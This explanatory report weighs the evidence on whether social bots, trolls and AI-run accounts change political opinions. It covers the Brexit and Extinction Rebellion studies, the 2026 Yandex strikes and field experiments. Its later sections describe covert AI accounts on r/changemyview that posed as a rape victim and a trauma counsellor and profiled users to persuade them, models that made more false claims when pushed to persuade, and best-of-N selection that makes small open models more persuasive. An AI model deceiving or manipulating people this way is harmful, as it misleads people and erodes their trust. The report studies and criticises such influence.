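Suppose 1,000 Leave supporters and 1,000 Remain supporters use Twitter. Of the Leave supporters, 400 are keen and 600 are lukewarm. On a given day, 80% of the keen ones post in favour of Leave, as do 30% of the lukewarm ones and 5% of Remain supporters. A pro-Leave bot whose tweets have no effect on anyone has 220 followers, of whom 160 are keen Leave supporters, 40 are lukewarm Leave supporters and 20 support Remain.

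| People compared | Followers who post for Leave | Others who post for Leave | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 23% | 41 points |
| Leave supporters only | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Keen Leave supporters only | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Matching means comparing each exposed person with an unexposed person who is similar in other ways. Here, matching people by the side they support removes less than half of the false effect. Matching by keenness as well would remove all of it, but researchers can match only on what the data contain. They may be able to infer something about keenness from past tweets, but much less about whether somebody has just lost a job or started watching a new television channel.

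Homophily can also make human accounts look more influential than they are. People probably resemble their friends more than they resemble the bots they follow, so a simple comparison would overstate the influence of friends more than that of bots. This fits the results of a study that used counterfactual graphs, which model what would have happened in a network under different conditions. The study found that bots influenced people less than other humans did, but that leaving out the controls exaggerated the difference.

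### Activists who replied to bots

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) studied tweets from late 2019 about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement. It used public profile information to match 303 people who had replied to a bot or commented on its tweets with 184 people who had joined the same discussion without directly interacting with one. It followed both groups for 30 days before and 30 days after the encounter.

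Like the panel studies, they compared changes instead of levels, subtracting the change in the matched group from the change in the exposed group. This method is called difference-in-differences.

People's tone became more negative after they met a bot. The effect was strongest among people who had been neutral about the movement, smaller among its supporters and absent among its opponents. People who met "astroturf" bots, which imitate grassroots political support, tweeted more afterwards, while those who met other kinds tweeted less.

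Support for the movement did not change detectably. Based on their tweets, ChatGPT sorted people into supporters, neutrals and opponents. Among those who met a bot, 9% became more neutral and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% of the matched group. Each difference has a margin of error of about 5 points because the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest change in opinion.

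The fall in tone is hard to attribute to the bots. Somebody who replies to a stranger about a protest is often already in an argument, and might have become just as irritable after replying to a human. Profile information cannot identify people who are about to get into a quarrel, so a better comparison group would have been people who had just replied to a human in the same conversation.

Bot detection is another problem. The researchers combined Botometer with their own models and classed 44,121 of 93,499 accounts, or 47%, as bots. They got similar results with other cut-offs, but that does not rule out error if the detector tends to mistake angry people for bots at every cut-off. If the 47% figure is right, people in the matched group must also have seen many bots, even if they didn't reply to any.

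The paper calls the cumulative effect of bots "profound" because bots post so much, but that conclusion goes beyond the data. The estimate comes from people who replied to a bot, whereas most contact with bots is scrolling past a post. There is also no reason to assume that a tenth encounter lowers someone's tone as much as the first.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Accounts counted | Outcome | Result |
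|---|---|---|---|
| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | 0.24% of accounts in the Brexit data | Number of human tweets in the next few hours | Rises after bots tweet |
| Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres | 47% of accounts | Tone of tweets over 30 days | More negative |
| Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres | 47% of accounts | Support for the movement | No detectable change |
| Eady and colleagues | Twitter's list of foreign accounts, mostly trolls | Survey answers and votes | No meaningful relationship |

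Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they measured. Those that suggest bots are powerful mostly measured the number or tone of tweets, while those that suggest bots are marginal measured the opinions people reported. These results can all be true, because a bot may provoke a supporter into writing three more angry posts on a subject she made up her mind about years ago.

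The results also depend on how each study identifies bots. The share of accounts counted as bots was nearly 200 times as large in the Extinction Rebellion study as in the Brexit study. Some of that difference may be real, since the discussions were three years apart, but the definitions probably account for most of it. The Brexit rule selects extremely active accounts, whose tweets could plausibly start a burst of activity. A definition that covers half of all accounts will include many ordinary people, so the measured effect of meeting a bot will be closer to the effect of meeting any account.

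A time-series estimate of bots' influence may include the effect of news, and a matched comparison may include the effect of being in an argument. Both errors usually make bots look more influential than they are. The panel studies are more likely to miss a small effect.

### Holidays in St. Petersburg

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems by using an outside event that changes how much bots or trolls post. The event must have no other connection with the outcome. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found that the Internet Research Agency's trolls posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays. Americans do not observe holidays such as Russia Day, so if opinion in the United States shifts on those days, the drop in posting is a possible reason.

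There were too few daily polls to use as an outcome, so the researchers used betting odds on the presidential election. They found that Trump's odds of winning fell when the holidays reduced trolling. To convert such a result into an effect per post, researchers divide one difference by the other:

$$\text{effect per post}=\frac{\text{average odds on holidays}-\text{average odds on other days}}{\text{average posts on holidays}-\text{average posts on other days}}$$

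If the odds fell by half a percentage point (an invented figure) when posts fell by 35%, removing all the posts would lower the odds by about 1.4 points. This assumes that every post matters equally and affects the odds within a day or so.

This design is better than comparing people who chose to follow different accounts, because Americans did not choose the dates of Russian holidays. But an election year has only a few of these holidays, and each can coincide with other news. In 2016, Defender of the Fatherland Day fell on the day of the Republican caucuses in Nevada, and Russia Day fell on the day of the nightclub shooting in Orlando. A few such coincidences could create or hide a correlation.

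Betting odds also measure beliefs only indirectly, because they reflect what a small number of gamblers expect other people to do. If gamblers use Twitter to judge public opinion, trolls could move the odds without persuading any voters. The method also works only for accounts run by people who take days off, since scripted bots and AI agents can post through holidays.

*Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, Rice and colleagues, 2019) studied the same trolls without using an outside event, by comparing weekly opinion polls with the number of retweets the trolls received. Trump's poll numbers tended to rise a week after the retweets did, by about one point for every 25,000 additional retweets. Clinton's showed no such pattern, and the polls did not predict later retweets.

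The order of events is weak evidence that the retweets moved the polls. When Trump had a good week, his supporters were probably more inclined to retweet anything that praised him, including posts by trolls. Polls take days to conduct and publish, so they would reflect the same good week later. The size of the estimate is also implausible. About 137 million people voted in 2016, so one percentage point was about 1.4 million voters, and each retweet would have had to win over about 55 of them. Ruck and colleagues note that the tweets were part of a larger campaign across several media, which could explain some of the estimated effect, but then the retweets only indicate how active the campaign was.

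### The strikes on Yandex in October 2026

In October 2026 many people believed they were watching a natural experiment. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, in Sasovo on 8 October, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. Charts showing "bot traffic" from Yandex falling almost to nothing then spread on social media. Users reported that accounts supporting Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD had gone quiet.

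Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, told the Warsaw Security Forum on 12 October that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms because there were fewer bots. Allnutt (2026) reported his remarks and researchers' objections in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*. Some news sites treated the charts as confirmation. For example, h.ua's *Удари по дата-центрах «Яндекса» різко скоротили бот-трафік* (2026) linked the fall in traffic to a weakened network of political bots.

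The figures in circulation counted several different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Down to 0.4% | Automated web requests from Yandex's network, compared with their peak in the previous two weeks |
| Down 94% | The same kind of traffic on 11 October, compared with the average for late September |
| Down 56% | Support for the AfD on social media, according to a Polish military analyst's post on X |
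| Down 84% | Posts by a set of suspect accounts on Facebook and Telegram on 8 October |

InternetUA's *«Стало легше дихати в соцмережах»* (2026) announces in its headline that the number of bots fell by 94%, but its text attributes the figure to a Euronews analysis of web traffic and adds that this traffic includes requests unrelated to politics. The AfD figures had even less support. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a newsletter's running check of the claim, cites a Czech news site's finding that a widely shared chart about the AfD had no source. The member of the European Parliament who had posted the chart said he should have checked it more carefully.

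### What Cloudflare's chart counts

The 0.4% came from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and blocks unwanted automated visitors. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic from AS13238* counts "HTTP requests from bots" from Yandex's own network. An HTTP request is what a browser or program sends to fetch a web page, and a bot here is any program that sends such requests. Yandex's search engine sends many because it has to read websites to list them.

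CeMAS, a German research centre that monitors disinformation, explained the mistake two days after Zelenskyy's speech. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, points out that the chart covers "verified bots", whose operators have identified themselves to Cloudflare. It showed a real collapse in web crawling on 11 October. Cloudflare can hardly measure social bots, because they imitate people, and it has data only on traffic to websites that use its services. Holnburger attributes the rumour to a misunderstanding of the word "bot" and to wishful thinking.

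A propaganda account could have depended on Yandex without appearing in the chart, for example if its operator used Yandex's language model to write posts but published them through an internet connection in another country. The chart is therefore not evidence that the strikes left propaganda accounts unharmed. Holnburger says the strikes could still have serious and lasting effects on Russia's digital infrastructure.

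Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) reports that search crawling stopped while malicious bots moved to other networks. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex* names Radist and Selectel as two of the companies whose networks the bots moved to, and reports that traffic from Yandex's search and cloud services stayed at 10–15% of normal.

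That headline makes the same mistake in reverse. The malicious activity in the article comes from programs that scan websites for security holes, not from accounts that spread disinformation, so Cloudflare's data cannot show whether the propaganda continued or stopped.

### The 84% fall

One of the figures came from social media posts. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, published a report on 15 October about accounts discussing 26 topics in Ukraine. It used Osavul, a commercial monitoring tool, to find 5,201 accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour. *Los bots rusos caen un 84 % tras ataques a Yandex* (Luis A., 2026) gives most of the daily numbers. The figure below for 6 October is the week's total of 22,664 posts minus the posts from the other days.

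| Date | Posts | Active accounts | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 3,741 | Not given | |
| 7 October | 4,032 | 1,526 | |
| 8 October | 660 | 258 | Sasovo data centre stops |
| 9 October | 2,231 | Not given | Kaluga data centre partly damaged |
| 10 October | 4,585 | Not given | |
| 11 October | 4,711 | 1,976 | Vladimir data centre stops |
| 12 October | 2,704 | 1,166 | |

Posts fell by 83.6% on 8 October, with falls of 90% on Telegram and 79.5% on Facebook. They recovered within two days, then fell again by 42.6% on 12 October. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Texty, *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* (2026), the Center concluded that strikes on data centres can restrict Russian influence by disrupting automated networks, but that the effect may be short-lived. It suggested that the strike at Kaluga caused no new fall because the damage was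 only partial.

This is better evidence than the Cloudflare chart because it counts posts by suspect accounts. The first fall was also too large and sudden to dismiss as ordinary variation without more data. But the Center did not show that the accounts ran on Yandex's servers or belonged to one organisation, and some may have been trolls or ordinary people.

The timing does not fit well either. The number of posts dropped on the same day as the strike on Sasovo but a day after the strike on Vladimir. On 11 October, when Yandex's automated web traffic was close to zero, the suspect accounts posted more than on any other day of the week. If they had depended on Yandex in general, that should have been one of their quietest days. They might have depended on something in Sasovo and moved elsewhere by the weekend, but then it is unclear why losing Vladimir would have affected them on Monday.

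The active accounts posted about 2.6 times each on both 7 and 8 October, so the fall came almost entirely from accounts that did not post at all. This happened on two unrelated platforms at once. An outage on the operators' side could explain this, but so could a fault that made Osavul miss most of that day's posts. A count of ordinary accounts collected with the same tool could have shown which explanation was right.

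Other monitoring groups got different results. LetsData, a Ukrainian company that tracks disinformation, found that the Russia-linked networks it followed had kept their usual weekly rhythm, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Disinformation monitor LetsData*. The Ukrainian group CAT-UA later found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on 8 and 11 October for three of the five topics it tracked, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*. The second drop came on the day the Center's accounts were busiest. The groups followed different accounts and topics, so the disruption may have affected only some networks. This evidence makes it plausible that some accounts were briefly disrupted, but not that there was a general silence.

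### What a valid test would have needed

America 2.0 listed the evidence that would have changed its assessment, including counts of posts with suitable controls, proof that a known operation had used Yandex, and a report from a platform. To measure an effect on the accounts' activity, researchers would have needed:

- a list of propaganda accounts drawn up before 8 October, so that nobody could select accounts because they had gone quiet
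- evidence of which accounts depended on Yandex, and for what
- daily counts of their posts for several weeks before and after, because two days cannot establish what is normal
- the same counts for propaganda accounts that did not depend on Yandex, and for ordinary users
- checks that the monitoring tool was working throughout

Researchers could subtract the change among the other accounts from the change among accounts that depended on Yandex. This comparison matters because the strikes did much more than switch off servers. They were the main news in Ukraine, so they changed what everybody was posting about. They also disrupted payments, taxis and cloud services in Russia, which could have kept real supporters of the Kremlin offline.

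Measuring an effect on beliefs would have required further data on how many of the accounts' posts people normally saw, and on what those people believed before, during and after the outage. Even then, a gap of one or two days would probably have been too short, because opinions formed over months do not disappear when the posts stop for a day. Platforms could avoid much of this difficulty by suspending known bots on a schedule they chose.

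The smaller claim that social media became more pleasant would have been easier to test. Researchers could have drawn a random sample of replies from each day in October and asked people to rate how hostile each one was without knowing its date, but nobody seems to have done so. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the supposed confirmation came from how social media felt to people rather than from measurements. People who have just read that the bots are gone are likely to notice friendly replies and overlook hostile ones.

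DiResta also writes that shrinking access to platforms' data makes such claims hard to check. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this data. Holnburger writes that applications take a long time, must concern a specific project and often fail, which makes the law of little use for an event that lasts four days.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been in single digits in most polls, had come first in the first round with 22.9% of the vote after campaigning mainly on TikTok. The court based its decision on declassified notes from Romania's intelligence services and interior ministry. The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign.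 They also described payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

The court ruled that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI, had given one candidate an unfair advantage and misled voters. It did not need to decide whether he would have lost without them, and neither the ruling nor the intelligence notes included an estimate of how many votes the accounts had changed. The gap between Georgescu's polling and his result doesn't measure the accounts' effect either, because polls may have missed some of his supporters, and part of the gap may be due to the influencers, who were real people with real audiences.

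The election results show how large an effect would have mattered. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidates in second and third place. The campaign would have put him in the run-off only if it supplied about one in six of his 2.1 million votes, or somewhat fewer if those voters would otherwise have chosen his closest rivals. But only 2,740 votes, about 0.03% of those cast, separated Elena Lasconi in second place from Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, in third. A campaign that took a few thousand more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi would have decided who faced Georgescu, and that effect would be far too small for a poll or an analysis of posts to detect.

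## Field experiments that put bots among real users

Researchers who run their own bots don't need a bot detector, and they can randomly assign people to meet the bots or not. If enough people take part, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, such as how angry people already were. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the bots caused the difference. However, some experiments with bots have not used random assignment, and few have measured beliefs.

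### Paying partisans to follow a bot

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that later supplied the panel for the 2017 study of Russian trolls. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, all regular Twitter users, and used ten policy questions to place each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later, they offered a random selection of people from each party $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. The participants had consented to the research but did not know what the bot would post.

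About 57% of the Republicans and 65% of the Democrats accepted the offer. To check whether they read the posts, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes. The bot also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each quiz, and about half the followers could identify the animal.

People who accept such an offer may differ from people who refuse, so the safest comparison is between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not. Republicans who received it became 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans (p = 0.008), so the liberal bot moved them away from liberal views. Democrats who received it became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

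This comparison understates the effect of following the bot, because it includes people who refused. If the offer alone changed nobody's opinion, then:

$$\text{effect of following}=\frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share of people who followed}}$$

Bail and colleagues estimated the effect for several definitions of "following".

| Republicans who received the offer | People | Estimated shift towards conservatism |
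|---|---|---|
| All of them | 316 | 0.12 points |
| Followed the bot for the whole month | 181 | 0.19 points |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | 0.31 points |
| Answered every quiz question correctly | 53 | 0.60 points |

The last two estimates cannot both be right. If 121 people had moved by 0.31 points and 53 by 0.60, the average for all 316 would be about 0.22 even if nobody else had moved, nearly twice the measured 0.12. The 0.60 estimate assumes the bot had no effect on people who answered only some of the questions, which is implausible because they had read some of its posts. The 0.19 estimate, a little under 0.2 standard deviations, is more credible.

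The bot supplied 24 posts a day, six times as many as the average person in the 2016 panel received from Russian accounts. But the participants were paid to attend to the posts, and Bail and colleagues acknowledge that people might otherwise ignore such messages. The posts also came from well-known people and organisations, so the experiment measured the effect of their words more than the effect of a bot. The researchers could not tell whether Republicans reacted to the opposing views or just to seeing more politics.

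Only 1,239 of the 1,652 participants are in the final analysis. If the bot annoyed some followers into quitting, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The participants were probably too scattered to influence each other much, which makes the comparison more reliable but also means the experiment could not measure how a campaign's effect spreads when it reaches whole groups of friends at once.

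### Hashtags and retweets

People might be more likely to repeat a message if they see it from several accounts. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 39 Twitter bots made by students at the Technical University of Denmark. The bots posed as people in the San Francisco area and gained about 25,000 followers. In November and December 2014, they promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and #turkeyface, which invited people to edit a celebrity's face onto a turkey.

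The researchers compared two explanations for how followers responded. In "simple contagion", each post has the same independent chance of causing a retweet:

$$P(\text{retweet})=1-(1-\rho q)^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of posts in a person's timeline, $q$ is the chance that she sees any one of them, and $\rho$ is the chance that a post she sees leads her to retweet. In "complex contagion", the chance of a retweet depends on how many different accounts she sees posting the hashtag, and it rises sharply around some threshold. Nobody knew $q$, so the researchers tried a range of values, and complex contagion fitted the data better at all of them. If they are right, ten bots that each post once can spread a message further than one bot that posts ten times.

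However, the experiment did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. The bots followed people and shared the names of those who followed back, so that the other bots could follow them too. People who followed eight bots may therefore have been unusually willing to interact with strangers. Suppose keen users retweet a hashtag 10% of the time and everyone else does so 1% of the time. If 10% of the people who follow one bot are keen, but 80% of those who follow eight are, the retweet rates will be 1.9% and 8.2%, even if the number of bots makes no difference. Mønsted and colleagues rightly argue that using bots reduces the problem of friends resembling each other, but people who follow many bots may still differ from those who follow few. They could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning how many bots showed each hashtag to each person.

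Some of the followers may also have been bots, because the team looked for accounts that advertised that they followed back, which it noted was common among bots, and removed only the obvious ones. Retweets are a particularly poor measure of belief here, because someone can share a picture of a turkey with a celebrity's face without believing anything new.

Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Bots and Political Influence*, had even less success influencing people. They asked 12 volunteers to open Twitter accounts and comment on three political broadcasts in March 2015, shortly before a British general election. Software attached to half of the accounts retweeted posts with the programme's hashtag and followed up to 100 people every five minutes. The volunteers did not know which accounts had the software.

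The paper gives results for nine of the accounts, none of which received any retweets or mentions, with or without a bot. The bots therefore had no detectable effect, but because both groups scored zero, the experiment can't distinguish a useless bot from a slightly useful one. The nine accounts posted about 360 of the 232,000 tweets the researchers collected, and the most popular had 12 followers. The result shows that cheap software does not make a new account influential within a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about networks of established accounts.

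Murthy and colleagues could have bought access to hijacked accounts with real followers, but rejected this as unethical and often illegal. They concluded that "the most effective bots may be the ones we cannot study".

### When people know that an account is a bot

A bot might influence people less if they know it's a bot. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. They created one account that looked human and another that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The same software ran both, so the experiment isolated the effect of the label.

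Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 subreddits on topics such as personal finance and books. They randomly divided them into nine groups of about 270. In eight groups, the users received a symbolic award worth $1 from either the "human" or the bot. A message with the award praised their logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said they had won a lottery. The ninth group received nothing.

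Activity fell after the intervention in every group, including the one that received nothing. Without that group, the awards would have seemed to discourage people from posting. The researchers had chosen people who had just posted, and Reddit users tend to post in bursts, so a quieter period usually follows.

Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the "human" than to the bot, so many must have noticed the label. No award made people post more. People who won the bot's lottery posted less often, wrote fewer words and used a less positive tone over the next 12 hours than the ninth group did. People the "human" praised for their morals received more votes on their later posts.

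These four differences are probably due to chance. The researchers compared eight award groups with the ninth on nine outcomes, which makes 72 comparisons. Even if the awards did nothing, we would expect about 3.6 of these to have a p-value below 0.05. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected values after getting mostly null results. A standard correction for 72 comparisons would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0007, and theirs was 0.009. They acknowledge that the effect of moral praise disappears under stricter tests.

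The experiment is therefore evidence that small awards have little effect, whoever gives them. A bot that argues with people for weeks might have a larger effect, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to accounts that simulate human conversation.

Smaller trials have found mixed reactions to AI accounts that identify themselves. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), an openly artificial account posted fact-checks under YouTube videos about dieting and the "manosphere". Some users debated with it or agreed, but one just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the bot had this effect even when people knew it was an AI, so a label doesn't always make people ignore a bot. But people can raise more arguments without changing their minds, and covert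 campaigns don't label their accounts.

### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known experiment with covert AI-run accounts. It took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, even partly, and the researchers used these deltas to measure persuasion.

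They described the method and first results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of AI reply:

- "generic" replies, written from the post alone
- "personalised" replies, for which another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments
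- "community aligned" replies, from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before an account posted it, usually within half an hour of the original post. The accounts did not disclose that an AI had written the replies.

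The abstract covers 1,061 posts, of which the researchers discarded 583 because somebody had since deleted them.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They also ranked the personalised replies above 99% of regular users and 98% of "experts", meaning users who had earned at least 30 deltas.

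### What the delta rates can support

The researchers randomly assigned only the type of AI reply each post received. The human comments were whatever other users chose to write, including careless replies and ones posted after the discussion had ended. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for how quickly a comment appeared, and comparing the AI with regular users is fairer than comparing it with all users. But neither adjustment makes the human comments equivalent to a randomly assigned group.

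The deleted posts are another problem, since people who did not enjoy the argument may have been more likely to delete their posts. The published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 remaining posts. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would have been 6.6% instead of about 15%. Even this worst case is more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the gap.

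A more serious weakness is that the experiment had no group of posts without an AI reply. Suppose 30 of every 100 posters would award a delta to somebody even if no AI replied. If AI comments persuade 17 of those 30 before a human comment does, they earn 17 deltas without increasing the number of people who change their minds. The researchers could have checked for this by leaving a random third of the posts alone and counting how many of those posters awarded a delta to anyone.

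The randomised comparisons are reliable but not very informative. If the three groups were about the same size, the difference of roughly 1 point between personalised and generic replies has a margin of error of about 8 points, so personalisation could have helped substantially or done harm. Community-aligned replies did about 8 points worse than generic ones, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This is some evidence that training a model on past winning comments made it less persuasive.

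A delta is better evidence of a changed belief than a retweet is, because the poster has publicly acknowledged a change. But she may have conceded only a minor point, and the researchers did not ask her again a week later. She had also invited people to change her mind, unlike most voters who meet a bot. Many other people probably read each exchange, but the experiment did not measure their opinions. The researchers also could not be sure that every poster was human. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the lack of controls for bots, trolls and the way the delta system works.

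Some of the AI's success may have come from lying, because the same argument may be more persuasive from a supposed survivor than from an ordinary stranger. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI comments, which the subreddit's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, and 65% appealed to experience as a source of authority. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

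The archive does not include the reply type or model for each comment, so outsiders cannot use it to repeat the comparison between the three types. Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 93% of the comments disagreed with the poster, a much higher rate than earlier studies found among people. The rate is high partly because the subreddit's rules require direct replies to a post to challenge it.

According to the abstract, no user publicly suspected the accounts of being AI. Covert accounts could therefore take part in a large forum for months without being exposed, though some users may have privately doubted that they were human. Many posters also credited the AI comments with changing their views. The experiment does not establish that AI is six times as persuasive as people, that the changes lasted, or that such accounts could shift opinion across a population.

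### The dispute over consent and deception

The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told their users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do this, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important.

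Reddit's chief legal officer was harsher, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish because of the ethical objections, not because anyone had found an error in the results. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised again and permanently stopped using the data.

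The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations. The principal investigator received a formal warning. According to Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to replies based on personal traits it had guessed, without asking for approval again.

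Other experiments also used deception without causing a comparable dispute. Indiana University approved Mønsted and colleagues' use of bots that posed as Californians. The London School of Economics approved the Reddit awards, although recipients had not consented and the "human" account was automated. Oda and colleagues avoided sensitive subjects and planned to explain the experiment in a public post afterwards. The Zurich accounts did much more. They invented traumas and profiled the people whose opinions they were trying to change, sometimes about painful subjects. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the subreddit was happy to help researchers who asked first, but could not accept active manipulation of its members.

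Asking each poster for consent would not have removed every objection, because the experiment could also harm the community. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, the subreddit becomes less useful to both its members and researchers. People who suspect that every stranger is a bot will respond differently in the next experiment.

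The best argument for covert experiments is that hostile operators already run campaigns without people's consent. If researchers never test covert accounts under realistic conditions, operators may know more about what works than the public does. But this argument justifies only experiments that can show what works. The Zurich design could not show how many people changed their minds because of the AI, so its deception produced less knowledge than the researchers implied when they defended it.

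A better design may not be ethically acceptable. In their later paper on Russian trolls, Bail and his co-authors described the most valid way to study trolls' influence as highly unethical. In their own bot experiment, they used one compromise, in which people agreed to take part without knowing what they would see. Experiments in which volunteers talk to a chatbot go further, because researchers can question them directly and explain everything afterwards.

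Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the Zurich experiment but do not want researchers to stop experimenting. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest consulting communities in advance and banning invented identities. A community could, for example, agree that covert accounts may appear during the year, without knowing when or which ones. Members might then read strangers' comments more warily, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of bots on people who had not been warned. Researchers could estimate the size of this problem by giving the same warning in some communities where they run no bots.

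## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI, and what they imply for a population

Researchers who recruit volunteers can choose at random who hears an argument and question everyone again months later, whereas the Zurich researchers could only count public concessions. Experiments with volunteers provide the best evidence that talking to a language model changes what people say they believe, but much less evidence about how many people would have such a conversation with an AI-run account.

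### The standard design

A participant reads a statement about policy and rates her agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns her to a written conversation with an AI that argues for the statement, or to a control, such as a chat about something unpolitical. Afterwards she rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings:

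$$\text{effect}=\bar{Y}_{\text{persuasion}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If the persuasion group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Subtracting the control group's score removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people think harder about a question the second time they see it.

Some researchers measure persuasion as the average change in agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 8 points on that scale could mean that everyone moved from 20 to 28 and nobody changed sides. Other researchers report the share of people who support the statement, in which case 8 points means 8 more supporters in every 100 people. Only a change in the share of supporters translates directly into a number of people.

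### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6.

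Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the messages had an effect of about 7 points. That figure may be more relevant to most people who encounter a bot, because they only read its posts. However, few people read a stranger's post as carefully as a paid participant reads a message.

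The researchers also randomly chose one of eight strategies for each conversation. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, had smaller effects than that basic instruction.

When the models used more facts, they often made more false claims. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

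An operator does not need the best model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second program to a small open model that can run on a laptop. The program picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The covert campaigns that officials described in September 2026 mostly used models without safeguards, so safeguards at the large AI companies would not necessarily stop an operator from using this method.

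### Voters and candidates

People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about the average policy. Lin and colleagues tested this in the United States, Canada and Poland, in a study published in Nature in December 2025. Participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates, and they knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

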